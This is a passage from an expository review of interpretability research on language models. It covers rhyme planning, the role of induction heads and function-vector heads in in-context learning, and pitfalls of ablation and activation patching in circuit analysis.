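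In Gemma-3-27B, the rhyme information moves from the last word to the line break during processing. Patching the last word changes the rhyme in early layers but loses most of its effect around layer 30, where patching the line break starts to work. Ma and Rui traced the transfer to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. Patching only the rhyme information that these heads carry switched the rhyme in 57% of lines, compared with 63% for replacing the whole activation at the best single layer. These rates are rough because they come from only five pairs of prompts.

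This experiment located the information that determines the rhyme, but it can't show whether the model plans. A model could copy the sound "-ight" to the line break and still not pick a word until the end of the second line. It could also leave the sound at the last word of the first line, attend to it while writing the start of the second, and plan then. An inactive line break therefore rules out the mechanism reported in Haiku, but not planning in general.

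### When an effect at one position is generic

Part of the case for planning in Haiku is that the edit worked at only one position. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) initially reported replicating this finding in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Adding a feature for a new rhyme word at one position sharply raised the word's probability, while adding it anywhere else had almost no effect. But that position was the last token of the prompt, just before the rhyme, so the model had only the rhyme left to write and nothing to plan. In a July 2026 correction, Jacopin acknowledged that the line break had no effect in these models.

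A follow-up in September, *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026), used a random-direction control to find out why the effect peaks at one position. Jacopin replaced the rhyme feature with ten random features, each promoting its own token, and tried them at every position. In Gemma, all ten had their greatest effect on their own token at the end of the prompt, as did nine of ten in Llama and six of ten in a small Qwen3 model. The remaining features had no clear peak.

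The last position feeds directly into the prediction of the next word, whereas an edit at an earlier position affects it only through attention heads. The location of the peak may therefore only show where any edit has the most effect. The height of the peak was more specific to the rhyme feature, which raised its word's probability to 48% in Gemma and 85% in Llama, while no random feature raised its own token's probability above 0.3%.

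The control shows that a peak at one position isn't evidence of planning by itself. But it doesn't explain the result in Haiku, because generic leverage should be greatest just before the rhyme, and Haiku's peak was at the line break, several words earlier. Repeating the control in Haiku would show whether random features peak at the line break there too.

Jacopin also had small models write a whole line. When Jacopin added the feature for "around" at the line break, Gemma 2 2B put that word first in 703 of 720 lines, then wrote the rest of the line as usual. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still rhymes with "about", as the original poem required.

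The last experiment used patching on Gemma 2 2B, the largest of the study's four models, with about 2.6 billion parameters. Jacopin took pairs of poems that were identical except for the last word of the third line and copied all the activations at the line break after that word from one poem to the other. The fourth line switched to the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases. Without the patch, the line had that rhyme in 4 of 1,260 cases, so the difference could easily be chance. The experiment could have detected a switch in as few as 1.4% of lines. The copied activations contained information about the different word, but the model didn't use it to choose the rhyme.

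### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Models | Intervention | Where it changed the rhyme | Effect on the words before the rhyme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1–32 billion parameters | Steering with average differences | Last word of the first line in all; also clearly at the line break in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B | They led to the new rhyme more often than chance |
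| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6–14 billion | Suppressing and boosting features | End of the first line, mainly in larger models | They changed, but didn't clearly help the new rhyme |
| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6–70 billion | Patching, checked with steering | Last word of the first line in most; also at the line break in Gemma-3-27B | Not measured |
| Jacopin | Four models, 0.6–2.6 billion | Adding features; patching in one model | Only just before the rhyme | The added word often opened the line |

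*The four studies of 2026 on rhyme in open models.*

Model size explains part of the disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen found more planning in larger models, and Jacopin tested none above 2.6 billion parameters. But the line break matters in Gemma 2 9B and not in Llama-3.1-70B, so architecture or training must also make a difference. Nobody has yet identified why the Gemma models differ.

The choice between steering and patching explains less. Ma and Rui tried both on the largest model of each family and reached the same conclusion with each, although steering had a larger effect at Gemma-3-27B's line break (85–95% of lines, compared with a peak of 63% for patching). Steering can also create effects that the model's own activations don't normally have. In Gemma 2 2B, adding a feature at the line break determined the next word in 98% of lines. When Jacopin instead patched in activations from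 another poem, the line opened with that poem's rhyme word in under 3% of cases.

The studies also differ in what they count as an effect. Maar and colleagues call planning universal because steering works at the last word of the first line and the words in between lead to the rhyme more often than chance. Hanna and Ameisen require those words to make the new rhyme easier to reach. A simple count of rhymes can be misleading. In Jacopin's steering experiment on Gemma, lines ending in the new rhyme sound rose from 21 to 38 out of 720, but many of them repeated the injected word. Among lines that had not already used that word before the end, the count fell from 20 to 4. Ratios can be misleading too. One edit to a Qwen3 model made a word nearly 34,000 times more likely but still left its probability below 1%.

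How researchers found their features also matters. Lindsey and colleagues worked backwards from "rabbit" to the features that had contributed to it in that poem. Jacopin didn't have the tools to do this, so he searched for features whose output directly promotes rhyming words. Such features tend to affect whatever word comes next. They were also inactive at the position where Jacopin's edits worked, so the edits couldn't have changed a plan that the features were already carrying. Patching avoids this problem because it needs no features, but Jacopin could use it on only one small model. Jacopin therefore describes the plan as "not recovered" rather than refuted.

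Among the open models, Gemma 3 27B comes closest to matching Haiku. Steering it at the line break changes the rhyme, and Maar and colleagues found that the words leading up to the rhyme change too. But they steered with averages over many lines that share a sound such as "-ight", so their result supports a plan for a rhyme sound, which is less specific than Haiku's plan to end the line with "rabbit".

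## Do induction heads explain in-context learning?

The story about induction heads is meant to explain in-context learning in general, so it is far more ambitious than the story about rhyme planning, which covers one narrow behaviour. In-context learning is a language model's ability to improve its predictions using material in the prompt, with no change to its weights. For example, a good model continues "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" with "Cairo", although the prompt contains no instruction to name capitals.

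An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the model more likely to predict whatever followed that occurrence. Researchers make a narrow claim, that these heads exist and copy patterns from earlier in the text, and a broad claim, that they drive most in-context learning.

### How an induction head works

Suppose a text contains the tokens A B, and later A again. Two heads in different layers work together to predict B:

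1. In an earlier layer, a *previous-token head* copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of B now carries a mark showing that B follows A.
2. When the model reaches the second A, the *induction head* in a later layer looks for a position whose mark matches A. It finds B and raises B's logit.

In a story about the Dursleys, this rule lets a model that has just read "Durs" predict "ley". It works for any A and B, even in random sequences the model has never seen.

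Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define an induction head by two behaviours on repeated random tokens. It must attend to the token that came next last time (prefix matching), and it must make that token more likely (copying). The usual induction score measures only the first. For a sequence of $N$ tokens given twice in a row, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, calculate it as

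$$I = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1} a_{N+k,\,k+1},$$

where $a_{i,j}$ is the share of its attention that the head gives to position $j$ while processing position $i$. In A B C D E A B C D E, the second A is at position 6, so the score counts how much attention it gives to position 2, the first B. A head that always attends to the right place scores 1.

A head can score highly without copying anything. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) found that two of the ten highest-scoring heads in an ordinary model with 1 billion parameters made the correct token less likely. The score can also miss heads that help. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), five heads identified by their behaviour accounted for 60.8% of a model's gain from copying, while a larger group that included them accounted for nearly all of it. The other heads in the group had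 almost no effect when removed one at a time.

### Testing the two-step mechanism

Redwood Research applied causal scrubbing to this mechanism in a transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs (*causal scrubbing results on induction heads*). The researchers evaluated the model only after tokens where copying tends to be useful. When they fed the model's two induction heads an unrelated text, the loss rose from 0.160 to 0.213. They measured how much of this 0.053 gap each version of the story recovered.

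An attention head compares a query from the current position with keys from earlier positions, then copies values from the positions that match. In the simple story, the query and values come directly from the tokens, and the keys come only from the previous-token head.

| Version of the story | Query | Keys | Values | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Simple story | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 2. Adds the average behaviour of all the first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
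| 3. Also lets the query and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 4. Also leaves several first-layer heads intact for the query and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| 5. Version 3, with a more exact account of how some heads shape the query | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

*Share of the loss gap recovered when the researchers scrubbed each part separately and all three together.*

The simple story left out a lot. For example, the induction heads may respond more strongly when two tokens in a row match than when only one does, which would explain why the third version did better. The fourth version scored highest, partly because it included fewer claims. The fifth scored slightly lower but was more specific. It treats three heads as attending only to the current token, though they attend to every copy of it. This makes little difference because all the copies carry the same information.

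The 35% wasn't a great surprise, since some of the researchers behind the 2022 study had guessed roughly that when they heard about the experiment. The narrow claim therefore holds, but even in a tiny model the two-step mechanism is only a rough description of how the heads find their match.

### The case for the broad claim

In-context learning has two common definitions. One is few-shot learning, which researchers measure as accuracy on a task after a few examples in the prompt. The other is any improvement in prediction as the text gets longer. Olsson and colleagues used the second, comparing a model's loss at the 500th token with its loss at the 50th. Later researchers call this the token-loss difference and usually write it so that higher is better:

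$$\Delta = L_{50} - L_{500}.$$

Olsson and colleagues chose it because it doesn't depend on which tasks a researcher picks, though they acknowledged it can't isolate specific behaviours. They studied 34 transformers, the largest with about 13 billion parameters, and gave six arguments for the broad claim.

| Argument | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
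| Induction heads and in-context learning appear at the same time | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Changing when the heads can form changes when in-context learning appears | Medium | Medium | Weak |
| Removing the heads reduces in-context learning | Strong | Medium | Not tested |
| Some of the heads also do more abstract tasks | – | – | Plausibility only |
| The mechanism could extend to abstract patterns | Weak | – | – |
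| Large models resemble small ones on these measures | – | – | Analogy only |

*How Olsson and colleagues rated each argument for the claim that induction heads drive most in-context learning. A dash means they gave no rating.*

The first argument is that induction heads formed during the same short window early in training in which the token-loss difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Neither change happened in a one-layer model, which can't form ordinary induction heads because they need input from a head in an earlier layer.

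The changes in the models' predictions during this window also fit the story. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at completing "The Dursleys", which appears several times. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" earlier. Copying would produce that error, but a general improvement in reading wouldn't.

For the second argument, the researchers changed the architecture so that each head could mix the current token's key with the previous token's key, which let a single layer perform induction. With this change, one-layer models also developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual.

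The strongest evidence came from ablations in small models without MLPs, where induction heads accounted for almost all of the token-loss difference. The researchers did not ablate heads in their large models, but they found heads there that did more than literal copying. One head in a 40-layer model matched words across English, French and German. Another, given lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same category. Both heads met the narrow definition of an induction head.

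For large models, the case rested mainly on timing. Olsson and colleagues pointed out that a model might learn to combine its layers during the window, which would allow many mechanisms to form at once. They also had only about 15 snapshots of each large model's training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* describes its evidence as "preliminary and indirect", a caution that people can easily leave out when they repeat the claim.

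*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) later confirmed the link in a small artificial task. Training only the three parameters that make up an induction head reduced loss nearly as much as training the whole model. But that task may be much simpler than the mixture of abilities a large language model learns.

### Removing the heads from larger models

Crosbie and Shutova (2024) ran the missing ablations on Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, and measured few-shot accuracy. In one task, the prompt contained four-letter sequences labelled "Foo" if they repeated a pair (X H X H) and "Bar" if they were random, and the model had to label a new sequence.

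With ten examples, Llama was right 91.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Removing the 1% of heads with the highest induction scores lowered its accuracy to 59.7%, while removing the same number of random heads from the same layers lowered it only to 85.9%. For InternLM2, removing the high-scoring heads lowered accuracy from 88.1% to 73.4%, while removing random heads lowered it to 86.9%.

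Crosbie and Shutova also tested whether the heads mattered because of induction. They left the heads in place but blocked them from attending to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier in the prompt. Llama's accuracy fell to 65.3%, nearly as far as when they removed the heads. The drop therefore came largely from losing the attention pattern that defines an induction head.

Ordinary language tasks gave similar results, with some exceptions. When Llama classified sentences as subjective or objective, removing the 1% of heads with the highest induction scores eliminated 63.8% of the benefit of ten examples, compared with 11.8% for random heads. Crosbie and Shutova concluded that induction heads are a fundamental mechanism of in-context learning, but noted that their experiments couldn't rule out other mechanisms.

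### Heads that carry the task

Researchers had already found a rival candidate in attention heads whose combined output, called a function vector, represents the task that the examples demonstrate. Adding this vector to the activations makes a model perform the task without the examples. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), adding a function vector to Gemma 2 2B raised its accuracy on one abstract rule from 1% to 86% with no examples in the prompt. With random vectors of the same size, accuracy was 0.5%.

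Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts. The head's score is the resulting rise in the probability of the correct answer $y$:

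$$S_{FV}(a) = f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a_t)[y] - f(\tilde p)[y],$$

where $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt, $a$ is the head's output, $\bar a_t$ is its average output for task $t$, and $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the probability of $y$.

The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score were mostly different heads. Seven models had no overlap, and the others had 5–15%. But the two scores were correlated. In most models, the typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90–95% of all heads, and the typical induction head ranked similarly high by function-vector score. Removing a large number of the heads with the highest induction scores therefore also removes some function-vector heads.

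Yin and Steinhardt dealt with this by *ablation with exclusion*. They removed the heads with the highest induction scores, except any in the top 2% by function-vector score, and then repeated the test with the two kinds of head swapped. Without exclusion, removing induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did. With exclusion, it hurt accuracy about as little as removing random heads in models with more than 1 billion parameters, while removing function-vector heads still hurt it greatly. The two kinds mattered about equally only in the smallest model.

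This is good evidence that earlier ablations overstated the importance of induction heads, but the comparison isn't entirely fair. Yin and Steinhardt picked function-vector heads by their effect on answers in few-shot tasks, and induction heads by where they attend. So it isn't surprising that function-vector heads affect few-shot answers more, even though the researchers picked and tested the heads on separate tasks. Excluding the overlap between the two groups also leaves heads that do both jobs intact. The result therefore shows that induction heads with no other role matter little for these tasks, but it doesn't show that induction is useless in heads with both roles.

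### The answer depends on the measure

When Yin and Steinhardt measured the token-loss difference instead, the ranking reversed. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this difference more than removing function-vector heads did, though the gap was smaller in larger models. Much of the apparent conflict with the 2022 study came from using one name for two different measurements.

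Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, also found that function-vector heads mattered more for few-shot tasks and induction heads mattered more for the token-loss difference. They tested three newer models based on a 3-billion-parameter design. Removing induction heads did more damage as the text got longer, as expected if these heads copy from earlier text, while the damage from removing function-vector heads mostly levelled off.

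The three models relied on induction heads to different degrees. One was an ordinary transformer, one had grown during training by duplicating its own layers, and one ran a block of layers twice. When Kapl and colleagues removed larger numbers of induction heads, the ordinary transformer lost less on both measures than the other two.

Repetition in text helps explain why the token-loss difference favours induction heads. Şahin and colleagues found that 31.7% of the positions in their training data repeated a pair of neighbouring tokens from earlier in the same passage. At these positions, a model could predict the second token of the pair by copying.

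### Do models need induction heads first?

Induction heads could still be essential during training, even if a finished model hardly uses them for few-shot tasks. In the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt saw induction heads appear around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training that later declined, while no head changed from a function-vector head into an induction head.

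Yin and Steinhardt considered two explanations. Induction may be a stepping stone that the model abandons once it learns something better. Or these heads may do both jobs, and their induction scores may fall because they divide their attention between the two. The second explanation doesn't easily account for why function-vector heads matter a great deal even when their induction scores are low. But watching heads change can't show whether they had to start with induction.

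Şahin and colleagues tested that by intervening in training. Their method, HAPAX, ignores a model's prediction errors wherever copying could supply the next token, so training does little to reinforce copying. After 5,000 steps, the HAPAX model continued repeated random sequences correctly 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model. A control that ignored the same number of positions at random reached 93.5%, so the reduced training signal didn't cause the drop. At some point in training, 12 of the ordinary model's 128 heads reached an induction score above 0.8, compared with only one in the HAPAX model.

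The researchers then gave both models 34 few-shot tasks that call for a new answer, such as naming a capital. In some of these tasks, the right answer can still turn up among the examples by chance, so they also ran a version that prevented this.

| Tasks | Answer may appear in the examples: ordinary / HAPAX | Answer never appears: ordinary / HAPAX |
|---|---|---|
| All 34 | 20.6% / 19.5% | 15.1% / 22.1% |
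| Three sentence-level tasks | 39.2% / 9.4% | 4.7% / 18.1% |

*Average accuracy with five examples in the prompt.*

The HAPAX model did about as well overall, and better when copying couldn't help. For tasks where the answer never appeared in the examples, both models started learning at about the same point in training. Function-vector heads still developed and mattered in the HAPAX model. Models can therefore develop this kind of in-context learning without first forming a large set of strong induction heads.

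On the three sentence-level tasks, however, the ordinary model's success depended almost entirely on having the right label in the prompt. This helps reconcile Crosbie and Shutova's results with Yin and Steinhardt's. "Foo" and "Bar" always appear among the examples, so a model can use induction heads to find and copy the right one.

HAPAX also changes how to interpret the 2022 timing argument. The ordinary model showed the familiar sudden rise in the token-loss difference, but the HAPAX model didn't. When Şahin and colleagues calculated the difference using only tokens that copying couldn't predict, the ordinary model had no sudden rise either. The rise that had seemed to show in-context learning emerging was mostly the model learning to copy.

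The models were small and had low accuracy, and the main comparison used one training run of each kind. Two more sets of runs and a pair of 2.8-billion-parameter models showed similar trends. Some copying also remained under HAPAX, so a small amount of induction might still be necessary.

### More induction heads, but not more reliance

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried the opposite intervention. They mixed snippets of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens into the training text, less often as training went on. They used the same amount of computation to train comparison models on natural text alone. In the two smaller sizes, the snippets made strong induction heads appear in earlier layers and slightly increased the number of heads with induction activity. The snippets didn't consistently improve few-shot performance. At 1 billion parameters,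 the model trained on natural text alone did best on a set of simple few-shot tasks.

The researchers then removed the top 2% of heads in each layer by induction score, or the same number of random heads.

| Parameters | Natural text only: induction / random heads removed | With copying snippets: induction / random heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% / +17.0% | −4.9% / +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% / −4.2% | −10.3% / +3.8% |
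| 1 billion | −19.5% / −4.0% | −14.5% / −2.6% |

*Change in the average score on the simple few-shot tasks, relative to the same model with all its heads.*

At every model size, removing induction heads did more damage to the model trained only on natural text. Sabry and Belz conclude that training can make a mechanism more visible without making the model depend on it more, perhaps because the snippets created several redundant copying heads.

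The evidence for this is clearest in the smallest model, but removing random heads there *improved* performance by up to 17%, a sign of how noisy these scores are. In the middle size, subtracting the effect of removing random heads from each figure reverses the ranking. At 1 billion parameters, the natural-text model had the stronger early induction peaks, so its greater reliance on induction heads isn't surprising. The study still shows that more induction activity doesn't reliably bring better in-context learning, contrary to what one would expect from the broad claim.

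### Which version of the claim survives?

The broad claim holds for small models without MLPs, if in-context learning means the token-loss difference. In larger models, induction heads still contribute substantially to that measure, mainly by copying repeated text. They also help with few-shot tasks whose answers are in the prompt, but function-vector heads are usually more important when the model must produce an answer that isn't there.

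Recalling a list in order should suit induction heads very well, because each item is a cue for the next. Bajaj and colleagues gave models ten lists of 14 letters, each followed by a copy except the last, which the model had to reproduce. They measured how often the model followed one letter with the next one on the list. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B did so with a probability of 0.98. Removing 50 induction heads lowered this to 0.28, while removing 50 random heads lowered it only to 0.90. In the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B, the probability was 0.00 after removing induction heads and 1.00 after removing random heads.

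The difference between removing induction heads and removing random heads wasn't always so clear. In the base Llama model, removing 25 random heads did slightly more damage than removing 25 induction heads. Removing 100 heads severely impaired both instruction-tuned models, even when the heads were chosen at random. Mistral and Gemma never learned the task reliably, so the researchers couldn't test them on it.

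There is also some evidence that induction extends to more abstract patterns. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave Gemma 2 9B examples of addition in which every answer was one too high, such as "1+1=3". After 16 examples, the model gave answers that were one too high on 86% of new problems. Ye and colleagues traced this to a circuit that resembles an induction circuit. At each example's answer, one group of heads attends to the previous token, and these heads probably detect that the answer is higher than expected. A later group attends from the new problem back to those answers and contributes the "+1".

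When the researchers replaced the output of six heads in the later group with their output on ordinary addition, the model returned to ordinary addition every time. Replacing six random heads had little effect. Adding the output of these six heads and three weaker ones to prompts such as "2=2, 3=" shifted the model towards answering "4". The heads therefore carry something close to the function "add one" rather than a particular token to copy.

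These heads carry information similar to what function-vector heads carry, and they find it much as induction heads do. Ye and colleagues found a similar circuit in Llama 2 7B, but none of its "+1" heads were among the function-vector heads that earlier researchers had identified.

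## How can an intervention itself mislead?

Removing induction heads made them look more important for few-shot tasks than they were, because some of the removed heads also had a second role. Interventions can also make an important part look unnecessary, put a network in a state it never normally reaches, or support several incompatible stories equally well. Researchers have encountered all of these problems with one circuit, which GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

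Wang and colleagues sorted the circuit's 26 attention heads into groups. The main steps are as follows:

1. *Duplicate-token heads* detect that "John" has appeared before. Two induction heads help, although here they signal where the first "John" was instead of predicting the next word.
2. *S-inhibition heads* (S for "subject") carry this information to the end of the sentence and steer later heads away from "John". Their main signal is the position of the repeated name, first or second, rather than the name itself.
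3. *Name-mover heads* attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

### When other parts take over

In the intact model, the three name movers contribute more directly to the right answer than any other heads. But when Wang and colleagues removed all three, backup heads took over and the model's performance barely changed. Someone who relied on this ablation alone would wrongly conclude that the name movers hardly matter.

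Wang and colleagues picked out the eight heads that contributed most to the model's output after the ablation. Only four had closely resembled name movers beforehand. Two had copied both names equally, and the other two had favoured the repeated name. The ablation therefore changed the mechanism the researchers were trying to observe. They suspect that the model learned to compensate because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but they didn't test this.

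The model's MLP layers show a similar pattern. Removing any one of them except the first left the model good at the task, but removing all eleven of those layers together made it unable to do the task. Perhaps the layers can compensate for one another, or perhaps removing eleven at once does too much damage. Either way, removing them one at a time couldn't show that the model can do the task without them.

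Researchers can detect compensation by stopping the other heads from reacting. Wang and colleagues found the name movers this way, using *path patching*, which changes what one head sends directly to the output while keeping the other attention heads as they were. Researchers can also remove groups of heads and then search again for heads that affect the answer. The completeness test also removes groups of heads, but 26 heads can form about 67 million groups, so researchers can test only a sample.

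### When the replacement is unnatural

To remove a head's contribution, researchers have to replace its output with something else. Using zero can do damage unrelated to the information the head carries, because later layers may depend on the head's average output. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zeros, which is partly why they used averages. An average removes the information about *which* name to output but keeps the information that a name should come next. Resample ablation, a third option, uses the head's activation on one other sentence.

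*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. It then recalculated the faithfulness of the circuit for names, originally 87%, in several ways.

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Activations from one other sentence instead of averages | Lower |
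| Ablating heads at every token, not just where the circuit doesn't use them | Lower |
| Cutting individual connections instead of whole heads | Higher |
| Averaging over more sentences to get the replacement values | Higher |
| Calculating a percentage for each sentence before averaging | Higher |

*How the circuit's faithfulness score responds to the method, according to Miller and colleagues.*

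Cutting individual connections at specific tokens most closely matches the circuit Wang and colleagues described, but the median score with this method was well over 100%. Scores also varied greatly between sentences, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent. This can happen when the full model's outputs for the two names are nearly equal, because the calculation then divides by a number close to zero. The average can therefore look good even when the circuit behaves quite differently from the model on many sentences.

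Different ablations can give different circuits even when researchers know exactly how a network works. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer built from a program that calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One connection carries information about each character's position, which is the same for every input. Resample ablation replaces this information with an identical copy, so the connection seems unnecessary, whereas zero ablation destroys the information, so the connection seems essential. An earlier study had marked three automatic search methods as imperfect because the methods used resample ablation while the study's answer key was based on zero ablation. With a matching answer key, all three found the circuit perfectly.

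The definition of "the circuit for choosing the name" depends partly on the choice of ablation. If the ablation replaces activations with zeros, the circuit must include the components the model uses to predict that a name comes next. It can leave them out if the ablation uses average activations, because the averages already carry that information.

One control is to repeat the test with several kinds of ablation and see whether the conclusion changes. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) did this when comparing the circuits that language models use to copy rare and common words. Under resample ablation, connections found for words of one frequency seemed to help slightly more with those words than with others. This advantage nearly disappeared under zero ablation and wasn't statistically significant under mean ablation, so it was probably a by-product of resample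 ablation. The zero-ablation result is less informative for the larger models, because zero ablation left them barely able to do the task.

### When a patch wakes a dormant pathway

Patching a whole component uses an activation that a real input produced, but patching only one direction within it combines parts of two activations and may create one that no input would produce. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can lead a researcher to attribute information to the wrong place.

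Suppose a component's activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 if Mary's name comes first in the sentence and −1 if John's does, but no later layer uses it. Changing the second would strongly affect the answer, but it is 0 on every normal input. The component therefore has no role in choosing the name.

Suppose a researcher patches from a sentence where Mary comes first, with activation $h_{\text{source}} = (1, 0)$, into one where John comes first, with activation $h_{\text{base}} = (-1, 0)$. Patching along a direction $v$ of length 1 gives

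$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + \big(v\cdot h_{\text{source}} - v\cdot h_{\text{base}}\big)\,v.$$

| What the researcher patches | New activation | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| First number only | (1, 0) | None, because no later layer reads it |
| Second number only | (−1, 0) | None, because it is 0 in both sentences |
| Both numbers | (1, 0) | None |
| The diagonal, $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ | (0, 1) | Large |

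Along the diagonal, the two activations differ by $\sqrt{2}$, so the patch adds $\sqrt{2}\,v = (1, 1)$ to $(-1, 0)$. The result is $(0, 1)$, so a difference in the first number has changed the second to a value it never normally has. The answer changes as if the network stored the order of the names along the diagonal. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction *disconnected* and the second *dormant*. Distributed alignment search can easily find their combination, because it looks for any direction that changes the output in the desired way.

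They found this effect in GPT-2 small. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the two names. The correct answer was the same in both, but changing the position signal should make the name movers copy the wrong name. They searched for a direction with this effect in two places. One was the MLP layer just after the last S-inhibition heads, a layer that Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little. The other was the residual stream after that layer.

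| What they patched | MLP layer: loss of preference / wrong answers | Residual stream: loss of preference / wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% / 4.2% | 140.7% / 74.8% |
| Only the part of it that later components read | 13.5% / 0.2% | 127.5% / 63.1% |
| The whole activation | −8% / 0.0% | 123.6% / 54.8% |

*"Loss of preference" is the average fall in the model's preference for the correct name. At 100%, it prefers neither name on average, and above 100% it prefers the wrong one.*

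The lower two rows are the controls. In the residual stream, the effect remains whether the researchers patch only the part of the direction that the name movers can read or the whole activation. In the MLP layer, the first control removes most of the effect, and the second slightly *strengthens* the correct answer.

This problem may be common in MLP layers. The one in this experiment has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its activations can't affect anything later. A search can therefore use many disconnected directions. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones.

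They found the same pattern when they made GPT-2 XL give the wrong location for a landmark. They think this pattern helps explain why other researchers could edit a fact by changing the weights of a layer that didn't seem to store it.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They think these directions are real facts about how networks spread information over many neurons, and they argue that the first control can condemn a perfectly good explanation. Makelov and colleagues had used a toy network that stores its input $x$ as $(x, 0, x)$ and calculates

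$$\text{output} = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x.$$

Only the third neuron carries $x$ to the output. Patching its value from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$ correctly gives 5. But part of that neuron's direction lies along $(0, -1, 2)$, a combination that cancels out in the output. When Wu and colleagues removed this part and patched the rest, the output was only 1.8, so the first control would wrongly count the neuron as an illusion.

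Wu and colleagues also consider the effect in the MLP layer too weak to matter. They interpret its 4.2% success rate as a failure to find anything, and note that the other measure can be large even when behaviour barely changes. For example, if a patch lowers the probability of the correct name from 50.5% to 50.25%, the model's preference for that name falls by about half, but its answer stays the same. They add that Makelov and colleagues found each direction in the landmark experiment using a single pair of facts and didn't test it on others.

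Makelov and colleagues had anticipated some of this. They tested the direction for name order on new names, objects and sentence templates. They also argued that several components usually share a task, so one that shifts the preference by nearly half is important even if it rarely changes the answer by itself. They acknowledged that the labels in their toy network are arbitrary, because rotating its hidden layer can make the "illusory" direction the one that carries the signal. But they argued that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix separate components.

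The reply shows that the first control can only warn of a problem, not prove one. But the two groups agree about where GPT-2 stores the order of the names. When Wu and colleagues ran their own search, they also succeeded in the residual stream after the same layer (70%) and almost completely failed in the MLP layer (4%). A researcher who reported only the 46.7% effect would have pointed to the wrong place, whatever we call the mistake. Patching the whole component is a simple way to catch this mistake, unless the component carries the same information in two ways that cancel out. Makelov and colleagues mention that possibility but think it is unlikely to be widespread.

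### When several stories fit equally well

An intervention can have exactly the effect a story predicts without ruling out rival stories. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this on networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

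They first looked for circuits within the network that computed XOR perfectly on their own, and found 85. They then tried two algorithms:

- Check that at least one input is true, check that they are not both true, and require both conditions.
- Check whether only the first input is true, check whether only the second is, and accept either condition.

Swapping the intermediate steps between inputs should have distinguished the algorithms, as with the two orders of adding three numbers, but both algorithms matched the network perfectly. There were 159 ways to match the algorithms' variables to neurons with 100% interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), so the tests did not narrow the explanation to one algorithm or to one place where the network carried it out.

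Méloux and colleagues discuss whether this matters. If someone only wants to predict or control a network, any explanation that lets them do so reliably may be good enough. But someone who claims that a network follows one procedure rather than another needs evidence that the other procedure fails.

The problem gets much worse when researchers may use arbitrarily complicated mappings between the algorithm and the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any algorithm for a task can be mapped onto any network that solves it. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations at every layer, that activations at each layer could in principle lead to any output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. If each activation identifies its input, a sufficiently flexible mapping can compute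 the value of the algorithm's variable and select an activation that produces the required output, so the mapping itself does the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

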